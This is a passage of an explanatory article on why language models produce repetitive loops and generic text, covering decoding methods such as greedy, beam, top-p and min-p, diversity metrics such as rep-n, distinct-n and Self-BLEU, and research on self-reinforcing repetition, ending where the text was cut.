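# Repetition and generic plots in text written by language models

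## What goes wrong when a language model writes, and how it is measured

A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The resulting writing is often good, but it goes wrong in a few recurring ways. The text can get stuck in a loop, repeating one phrase until something stops it. It can make the same point repeatedly in different words. A story can also closely resemble the model's other stories. Researchers use the term "degeneration" when generated text declines into loops or empty, generic wording.

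Complaints about repetitive and generic text are about as old as neural text generation. In the mid-2010s, the complaint was that dialogue systems answered almost any remark with a safe phrase. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, showed one whose top-ranked reply was "I don't know" whether it was asked its name, its age or what it was doing. Around 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2 and similar models, attention moved to loops, in which a model repeats the same text over and over. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, say that loops became less severe as models grew and were trained to follow instructions, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In their tests, one small reasoning model looped in 30% of its attempts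 at competition mathematics when the software always chose the most probable next word. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, report that small models for transcribing scanned documents sometimes repeat themselves up to the length limit, and that one such request can nearly double the computing time for a whole set of requests. Models that seldom loop are more often criticized for stock answers and stories that sound alike.

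### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. It predicts each token from the context, which is the text before that token, including whatever the model has already written. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a simplified example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model computes a new set of probabilities from that. Each choice therefore affects later predictions, whether it was good or bad.

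The probabilities come from training on a very large body of human text. At each position the model assigns some probability to the token that in fact comes next, and training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here T is the number of predictions. If the true next word in the example is "all", the loss at that position is 0.82 (with natural logarithms); if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. Suppose that some context leads to "cat" six times in ten and to "dog" the other four. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training text, and overconfidence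 raises it. The loss has no term for the quality of a paragraph or a plot. During training, the context is also always the human text, never the model's own output. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. Researchers disagree about how far either teacher forcing or the lack of a term for quality explains repetition.

Decoding turns a language model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same model with the same context gives the same text every time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models because the output is generic and often repetitive.

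Beam search looks a little further ahead than greedy decoding. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most likely next token has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a pair whose probability is 0.18. A beam of two keeps both A and B and finds the pair with probability 0.36. Beam search is therefore better than greedy decoding at finding probable text, but that is useful only when the goal is probable text.

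Plain sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so in the four-word example "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred and "that" eight times. A real vocabulary has thousands of rare tokens, each very unlikely, but together they come up often enough to produce odd sentences. Top-p sampling excludes them by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Temperature changes the probabilities themselves. The software divides each of the network's raw scores by the temperature, then a function turns the results into probabilities. This never changes the ranking of the words, only how far apart their probabilities are. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is almost greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, all four words have probabilities between 0.23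 and 0.27.

### A model small enough to work by hand

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens. The simplest useful case is the bigram model, which uses only the previous word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier chapter of the textbook, estimate its probabilities by counting. The probability of "cat" after "the" is the number of times "the cat" occurs divided by the number of times "the" occurs.

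In this example, the whole training text is *the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat and the cat saw*. It has fifteen words and a vocabulary of five. "The" occurs five times, three times before "cat" and twice before "dog". The final "saw" isn't counted because no word follows it. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the word that follows the one on the left.

| Current word | the | cat | dog | saw | and |
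|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| saw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These fractions also minimise the cross-entropy loss for a model that conditions only on the current word. Even so, greedy decoding from "the" gives *the cat saw the cat saw the cat saw*, without end. Greedy decoding chooses the next word from the current word alone, so once a word repeats, everything after it repeats too. With five words, that must happen within five steps. Sampling from the same table escapes the loop quickly. The chance of one more lap is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1, or 0.4, and the chance of ten more in a row is about one in ten thousand.

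This explanation doesn't transfer to large models. As long as the text fits in the model's window, a large model's context holds everything written so far, so the context is never exactly the same twice. When such a model loops under greedy decoding, the repeated token has to remain the most probable even though the context keeps changing, and the bigram table doesn't explain why it would.

Even short contexts carry a lot of information. Jurafsky and Martin compare n-gram models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On *Wall Street Journal* text, a model with no context had a perplexity of 962, a bigram model 170, and a trigram model, which looks two words back, 109.

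### Loops, restatements and stock plots

In a verbatim loop, a model writes the same span of tokens over and over. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the start of a passage about an aircraft in trouble. Under greedy decoding, the model repeated "We're going to crash" until the sample ended.

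Semantic repetition means telling the same point or event again in different words. Here is an invented example: *Mara was afraid of the lake. The water frightened her, as it always had. She did not like to go near the shore, because lakes filled her with dread.* The sentences are grammatical and no two-word sequence appears twice, but the story does not advance after the first sentence.

Generic content is text that would fit almost any prompt, or that many separate outputs share. Suppose someone asks a model three separate times for a story about a lighthouse. In each story, a lonely keeper finds an object (a letter, a diary or a photograph) and has forgiven a dead father by the last page. Any one of these stories might seem acceptable to a reader who hadn't seen the other two.

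These are separate failures because a text can have one without the others, and a remedy can remove one and leave the rest. When Li and colleagues added a method that favours candidate replies that differ from each other, the replies became more varied in vocabulary but not in meaning, as "I haven't a clue" differs from "I don't know". A higher temperature makes an exact repeat less likely at every step, but it doesn't change the ranking of the next tokens, so there is no obvious reason for it to produce a new plot. The causes may therefore differ too, and evidence about loops doesn't necessarily apply to stories.

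These failures can overlap, though. Welleck and colleagues also show a basketball biography in which the player joins an all-star team on February 3, 2012, and then, in nearly the same sentence, again on February 5. They call this structural repetition, in which the wording repeats while a detail changes. One failure can also turn into another. In a trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, a small reasoning model first derived the same fact several times while working on a counting problem, and later began repeating a single sentence and never stopped.

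### Counting repeated words

The commonest measure of repetition inside one text is rep-n, the share of its n-grams that are repeats. For a text of L tokens,

$$\text{rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{L-n+1}$$

where the denominator is the number of n-grams the text contains. Take the first eight words of the bigram model's loop, *the cat saw the cat saw the cat*. They contain seven bigrams, of which three are different ("the cat", "cat saw", "saw the"), so rep-2 is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. On real text, Welleck and colleagues found an average rep-4 of 0.44 for their model's greedy continuations and 0.006 for the human ones. The crashing aircraft scored 0.79. The basketball biography, to a reader hardly less broken, scored 0.28, because each new date interrupts the match.

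Rep-n's main weakness is that it can miss the problems in a passage like the one about Mara, which scores zero even on bigrams. It can also penalize good writing that repeats words for good reasons. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an encyclopedia passage on generals' overcoats, which has to mention rows of buttons more than once because the rows distinguish the ranks. A rep-n score therefore means little without the score of comparable human text beside it. The score also depends on the script in which a text is written. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), the average rep-2 of ten Japanese novels rises from 0.60 in their normal script to 0.78 when they are written only in phonetic characters.

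Average repetition scores also don't distinguish one severe loop from slight repetition across many texts. If one text in ten scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, the mean is the same as if all ten scored 0.08. Pipis and colleagues avoid this by counting the responses that loop, meaning those in which some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. This threshold will rarely flag a text that isn't looping, but it will miss most semantic repetition and loops in which a date changes.

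Distinct-n turns the ratio round and usually pools many outputs:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams in all outputs together}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams in all outputs}}$$

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses this form. For the eight-word sentence, distinct-1 is 3/8, or 0.38, and distinct-2 is 3/7, or 0.43. Li, Galley and colleagues, who introduced the measure for dialogue, divided by the number of words in both cases, which would give a distinct-2 of 3/8. Papers don't always state which version they use. For a single text, distinct-n is 1 minus rep-n, but the two measures can differ when distinct-n is pooled over several texts. If a system answers each of two questions with "I do not know", each answer has a rep-2 of zero, but the pair has a distinct-2 of 3/6.

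Its known defect is that it falls as texts get longer, because a writer soon runs out of new words but never out of old ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier when they measured children's vocabulary. Their correction divides the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect in C random draws from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

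$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

For the eight-word sentence and its five-word vocabulary, the expected number is 4.16 and the score is 0.72. Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with human judgements of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Real words are not equally likely, and Liu and colleagues found that the corrected score still drops with length on Twitter text.

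### Comparing outputs, and comparing meanings

Stock plots call for a comparison between outputs. Self-BLEU borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Each output takes its turn as the candidate while all the others serve as references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it, for a set S of outputs, as

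$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\,S\setminus\{s\})$$

A high value means that the outputs share much of their wording. The score is slow to compute on large collections because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) therefore recommends adding a faster measure, the compression ratio. All the outputs are joined into one file and compressed with an ordinary tool such as gzip, and the original size is divided by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well and gets a high ratio. The same paper shows that differences in length can make the ratio badly misleading. News articles by human journalists, about 450 words long, scored as more redundant (2.62) than GPT-4's 55-word summaries of them (2.36). All these scores measure wording, so three lighthouse stories written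 in different vocabularies would look diverse. Detecting that kind of repetition requires comparing the events of the plots.

For meaning, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sentence or a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when the directions coincide, and the average distance among k of them is

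$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) applies this formula to groups of sentences, some of them from a single document, where a low value may indicate semantic repetition. *Multi-Novelty* (2025) averages the same distance over separate responses, where a low value may indicate generic content. A low value is not conclusive in either case. The sentences of any coherent paragraph have similar embeddings, so D alone cannot distinguish a paragraph that repeats its point from one that stays on its subject. Meaning-based scores are also not always sensitive enough. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, BERTScore, a related measure that matches texts token by token using embeddings, gave an average similarity of 0.683 among human-written summaries and 0.684 among GPT-4's.

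A text can also score well on any of these measures without being a good story. Random words would do very well on rep-n. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, and compared them with seven automatic scores. Two of these measured diversity, using length-corrected distinct-n and an embedding distance between sentences. Most correlations fell between −0.2 and 0.2, and those for the two diversity scores were slightly negative, so if anything, readers preferred stories with less variety. A rise in distinct-n is therefore poor evidence of better writing. The study doesn't show whether the measures count repetition correctly, because the readers judged single stories for creativity. A language model used as the judge also did poorly,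 giving every machine-written story full marks for creativity, while the human readers rated the two groups 3.27 and 3.16 out of 5, too close to tell apart.

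## Why the most probable text is dull

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for text that the model rates as probable. The model learned its probabilities from human writing, but even if every probability is correct, the most probable text differs from ordinary text.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate the difference between the most probable sequence and a typical one with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with all heads, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time, and about 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

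Information theory has a definition for the sequences one does see. A sequence y of length T is typical if its average negative log-probability is close to the entropy H, which is the average negative log-probability of a single flip:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log p(y)-H\right|<\varepsilon$$

For this coin, the entropy H is 0.97 bits per flip, so a typical long sequence has a probability of about 0.51 per flip. The all-heads sequence has a probability of 0.6 per flip, which is too high for it to be typical.

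Greedy decoding applied to the coin would write "heads" forever, so, as with the bigram model, repetitive output doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. But coin flips are independent of each other and words are not, so the coin example explains why the most probable text would lack variety, but not why a model would repeat a whole sentence word for word.

### How far human text is from the maximum

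Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared decoding rules on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave the model openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each rule. They then computed the perplexity of the continuations under the same model. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

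| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that the model gave the human tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the beam-search tokens. Greedy and beam-search outputs also have higher self-BLEU scores than human texts, which means they share more wording with each other. Searching for probable text therefore makes the outputs more generic as well as more repetitive.

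Beam search appears to repeat less than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduce repetition largely by producing shorter texts. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, the most probable continuation was to stop immediately. Meister and colleagues cite a similar result from machine translation, where the most probable output was usually the empty string. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing.

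Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is improbable because people avoid stating the obvious, and they therefore doubt that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. The conjecture may be right, but the gap in perplexity is weak evidence for it. The same kind of gap separates the most likely sequence of flips of a biased coin from typical sequences, where no one is trying to be informative.

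### Why "I don't know" scores so well

In dialogue, a safe reply can be the most probable one even if few people would give it. Suppose 90% of people answer "What is your name?" with a name, spread evenly over 100 names, and 2% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply.

Li and colleagues' model, trained on film subtitles, scored "I don't know" as more probable than specific answers to simple questions. As a reply to "What is your name?", the phrase had an average log-probability of −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". For "How old are you?", the scores were −0.79 for "I don't know" and −1.64 for "Twenty-five". The phrase is common in the training data, occurring in 0.45% of sentences. Searching more thoroughly for the most probable reply made the output less varied. On Twitter data, distinct-2, a measure of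 variety in word pairs, was 0.107 with a beam of 200 and 0.148 with greedy decoding, which more often misses the most probable reply.

Their remedy was to look for the reply that shares the most information with the prompt. For a prompt S and a reply T, the rule is

$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\{\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)\}$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The second term subtracts whatever probability the reply would have after any prompt at all. In the invented example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 2% of replies in general. With λ = 1 its score is log(0.02/0.02), or 0. If "My name is Robert" makes up one reply in 100,000, its score is log(0.009/0.00001), or 6.8, and it wins easily.

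The subtraction also penalises fluent sentences, because they are probable in general. Li and colleagues found that it favoured ungrammatical replies, so they restricted the penalty to the first few words. Their second version generates candidate replies in the ordinary way, then reranks them partly by p(S|T), the probability of the prompt given the reply. This keeps the replies grammatical, but *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that it requires training another model in the reverse direction and starting from a varied list of candidates.

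On Twitter data, reranking raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270 and brought the replies closer to human reference replies. It helped less on film subtitles, where four stock sentences had made up 32% of the original model's replies. There it reached a distinct-2 of only 0.030, against 0.066 for the subtraction, probably because the candidate replies were already dull. Human judges preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the original ones, but the judges had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones, so this doesn't show that users would share this preference.

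### Sampling without the tail

Plain sampling doesn't search for the most probable text, and in the GPT-2 test it almost never looped. But its output had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, and much of it was incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the rare tokens to which the model gives too much probability in total. Truncation samplers remove the tail, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draw from those. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason why this works. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

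The samplers differ in where they cut. The table shows an example from an invented model with a vocabulary of seven words, given the context "The keeper opened the". The first column gives the model's probabilities, and the others give the probabilities after each sampler's cut.

| Next word | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.2 | Locally typical, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
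| door | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | – |
| letter | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| window | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| box | 0.10 | – | 0.11 | 0.12 | – |
| lamp | 0.06 | – | 0.07 | – | – |
| sea | 0.05 | – | – | – | – |
| seven | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and its weakness is that k is fixed. Nearly all candidates except one are wrong after "Once upon a", but a k of 40 still keeps 39 others. The same k discards most of the hundreds of tokens that would be fine after "Her name was". In the GPT-2 test, a k of 40 gave text with a perplexity of 6.88, well below the human figure. Adding a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, brought repetition back up to 8.86%.

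Top-p sampling keeps five words here, because the first four add up to only 0.86. It keeps fewer candidates when the probability is concentrated on a few words and more when it is spread out. If p is too low, top-p sampling approaches greedy decoding and produces the same loops. Holtzman and colleagues, who invented top-p sampling, combined human ratings with the model's probabilities to score how hard each method's text was to tell from human text. Top-p scored 0.97, top-k with a k of 640 scored 0.94, and top-k with a k of 40 scored 0.19.

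Min-p keeps only the words whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold in the example is 0.2 × 0.46, or 0.092, and four words pass. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced the rule and claimed that it improves both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. They found that the original researchers had left the human scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, out of the analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p in 12 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one advantage for min-p remained significant, in quality at a temperature of 3. In the original researchers' second human study, min-p again did better only in conditions where every method scored worse than it did at lower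 temperatures.

Locally typical sampling applies the idea from the coin example to each word. Meister and colleagues argue that people tend to choose words that carry about as much information as expected at that point. The rule first computes the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is 1.58 here (with natural logarithms) and corresponds to a probability of about 0.21. It then ranks the words by how close their negative log-probability is to 1.58. "Letter" comes first at 1.83, then "window" at 1.97, "box" at 2.30 and "door" at 0.78. The rule keeps words from the top of this list until their probabilities add up to at least τ. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only "letter" and "window" and discards "door", the most probable word. With τ = 0.95, it keeps every word except "seven".

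Locally typical sampling has only a small measured benefit for stories. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories and scored the repetition in its output. Human stories scored 0.28, locally typical sampling 0.30 or 0.31 depending on τ, and top-p 0.30 or 0.35 depending on p. With a good choice of p, top-p did just as well. Average human ratings for all the methods were between 4.09 and 4.15. The lower τ scored 0.78 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, while most of the other methods scored above 0.9.

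### Contrastive methods

Contrastive decoding returns to the idea of subtracting what is probable anyway, but it gets that estimate from a smaller model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Small as a typical pair. As *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) defines it, the score of a token v is

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(v)-\log p_{\text{small}}(v)$$

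and only tokens with at least a fraction α of the large model's highest probability are eligible. This is the same cut as in min-p. The method assumes that the small model has the same bad habits as the large one, only more strongly.

Suppose the small model gives "door" 0.60, "letter" 0.08, "window" 0.15 and "box" 0.10. With α = 0.2, the scores are −0.27, 0.69, −0.07 and 0, so the method picks "letter". If the small model gives "seven" 0.001, its score is log(0.03/0.001), or 3.4, so without the cut the method would pick "seven" and the output would read "The keeper opened the seven".

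Contrastive decoding requires running two models, and it may not reduce repetition in current ones. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline when testing their own method on three instruction-tuned models. They counted how often a new token extended a run of at least four tokens that the text already contained. The rate was 0.145 with contrastive decoding and 0.124 with no intervention, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison was meaningless for the smallest model, which was used as both models because no smaller one was available. Leaving it out lowers the rate for contrastive decoding only to 0.140.

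Contrastive search, which comes from *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), uses one model and penalises similarity to the text so far. Each token has an internal representation h, a list of numbers that the network computes for it in context. Among the k most probable tokens, the method picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\max_j\cos(h_v,h_{x_j})$$

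where the maximum runs over all the earlier tokens x_j. Suppose the story has already mentioned a door, so that "door" has a highest similarity of 0.95, while "letter" has 0.50, "window" 0.70 and "box" 0.55. With α = 0.5, the scores are −0.245, −0.17, −0.28 and −0.225, and "letter" wins again. With α = 0 the method is greedy decoding.

The penalty applies to necessary repetitions, such as a character's name, as well as tedious ones. Its effect also depends on the directions of the model's representations. If they all point in nearly the same direction, every candidate gets nearly the same penalty and the method again behaves like greedy decoding. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) examines this dependence in detail.

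### Samplers on current models

Most of these comparisons used GPT-2. Tests on newer models suggest that the choice of truncation rule matters little at ordinary temperatures but a great deal at high ones.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models on 50 questions from a school mathematics benchmark and 50 from a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Under plain sampling, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam questions as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The losses came from more outputs running to the length limit or never stating an answer, not from more wrong answers. Truncation recovered most of the loss. Among models that held their accuracy, no truncation rule showed a clear improvement over plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest measured gain was 3.3 points, although with so few questions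 La Rosa couldn't rule out a true gain of up to 9.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found the same split on 29 models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. In one test, they gave a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters 100 software bugs to fix. At a temperature of 1, it fixed between 33 and 37, whichever sampling rule they used. At a temperature of 2, it fixed none with top-k or top-p, but 51 with top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score.

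Top-p and min-p lose quality at high temperatures because most software applies the temperature before choosing the candidate tokens. This flattens the probabilities, so top-p needs far more tokens to reach its total. At one point in a story by a Llama model, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of candidates under top-p from 4 to 51,845. Top-nσ keeps the same candidates at any temperature, because the temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number. When Roush and colleagues chose the candidates at a temperature of 1 and applied the higher temperature afterwards, min-p also kept its quality up to a temperature of 3. Top-p recovered only in part, because it includes unlikely tokens even at a temperature of 1 when the model is uncertain about the next token.

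However, text can keep a stable quality without being varied. In a test on ten models, the median number of candidates under top-nσ was one at both temperatures, so at least half of the steps had only one option. Top-nσ is therefore safe at high temperatures partly because it stays close to greedy decoding.

### How much of the blame belongs to decoding

The GPT-2 test is the best evidence that decoding is to blame for repetition. Switching the same model from greedy decoding to plain sampling cut repetition from 74% to 0.22%, slightly below the human rate. If only the model were at fault, changing the decoding rule should not have had such a large effect.

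The same test also shows that the model's probabilities were wrong. If they had been right, text sampled from them would have had about the same perplexity as human text, but its perplexity was 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues also found that the model gave a phrase a higher probability each time the text repeated it, although human writers rarely repeat phrases over and over. So some of the repetition comes from the model's probabilities, and sampling makes it less likely to appear in the text.

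Even a perfect model's top predictions can repeat recent words more often than real text does, just as the top prediction for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is heads on every toss. Another well-known finding, by Welleck and colleagues, is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than it looks. When their model was given human text, its top prediction was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word was one of them only 49% of the time.

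A cleaner test would use a model whose probabilities are known to be exact. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built artificial languages for which they could calculate every next-token probability. Changing the temperature strengthened or weakened the statistical links between distant tokens, but the text never switched abruptly into a rigidly ordered state. Other researchers have reported an abrupt change to repetitive text in GPT-2 at low temperatures. The contrast is weak evidence that the trained network may contribute something that low temperature alone doesn't, because Kühn and Rosenow measured correlations rather than loops.

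Sampling also leaves much repetition in place. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested current models with default sampling settings. Qwen3-4B never looped on prose prompts but looped on 21% of prompts for structured output such as lists and records. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. Top-p sampling can make a loop inescapable by removing every alternative to the repeated token. Weidmann and colleagues still found loops in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, though fewer than in small ones. Welleck and colleagues add that a sampler often moves to a similar phrasing because the underlying model hasn't changed. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) makes the same objection and reports that sampling gives poor results on tasks where the input largely determines the output.

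Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at a temperature of 1, and had another model grade the text section by section. The grade fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule, though some of that decline may come from forcing the models to continue past a natural ending. At that temperature, top-p with p = 0.9 typically left only two candidate tokens, so most of the narrowing had already happened in the model's probabilities before the sampler removed any tokens.

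## How a repeated phrase becomes a loop, and what breaks it

Greedy decoding from a model that conditions on only a few previous tokens must end in a loop, unless the text stops first. An n-gram model with a vocabulary of V tokens has at most Vⁿ⁻¹ different contexts, so one of them must recur in a long enough text. Greedy decoding then repeats whatever followed that context the first time, and the text cycles forever, as it did with the bigram model. Pakniyat (2026) treats language models as dynamical systems and proves the same result for any model whose window drops the oldest tokens once it is full, including large ones.

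Generation stops when the decoding rule picks a special end token, and some rules may never pick it. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model that always finishes under plain sampling but can run forever under a rule that discards unlikely tokens, because the end token can be one of those discarded at every step.

For a model with a long context, the guarantee has little practical importance, because the loop could start later than any text anyone will ever generate. Even a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a table of moves from one context to the next, and for GPT-3 that table has about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves. Real loops start much earlier. In Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 test,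 every text fitted easily within the model's window, so no context can have occurred twice, yet most of the greedy continuations ended in repetition.

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) let 17 language models see only their last two tokens and ran greedy decoding from 96 random starts. In eight models, at least 30% of the starts ended in a single token that repeated itself, often a line break. When the window grew to 16 tokens, these self-repeating tokens disappeared in four of the six models tested. Even a modest context therefore seems to break single-token loops in most of these six models, though longer cycles could remain because the measurement counts only single tokens.

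An earlier theory, from *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), assumes that each word depends only on the word before it. It attributes repetition to "high-inflow" words, which many other words lead to, and proposes merging such a word with its predecessor into one token. Vera Zúñiga compared the inflow of the tokens where the two-token models got stuck with that of 50 other tokens of similar frequency. The sticking token had the higher inflow in only one of 13 models. In this setting, loops tend to form on common tokens, and inflow explains little beyond frequency.

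### Each copy makes the next one more likely

A better explanation has to take the long context into account. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They repeated a sentence in the model's context up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each token in every copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

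After a single earlier occurrence, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time, even in the random strings. Their probabilities kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off, an effect called self-reinforcement. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and levelled off at a higher probability. Greedy decoding tends to write probable sentences, which are the ones most prone to repeat.

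This explains what the bigram table could not. Each copy changes the context in a way that makes another copy more likely. The share of tokens that were the model's top prediction also rose with the number of copies, which is enough for greedy decoding to continue the loop.

The model can't have learned this directly from loops in its training text, because only 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier, a shortcut that is useful for names and set phrases. They did not test this explanation, which depends on circuits that the next section describes.

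Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. They report log-odds, ln(q/(1−q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues the loop. After 200 copies, the median was between 6 and 18, depending on the model. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975, and log-odds of 18 to more than 0.99999998. Self-reinforcement therefore isn't limited to a model trained only on Wikipedia, and instruction tuning hasn't removed it.

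### Training the effect away

Xu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by further training. Their method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and applies this loss to each token of the later copies:

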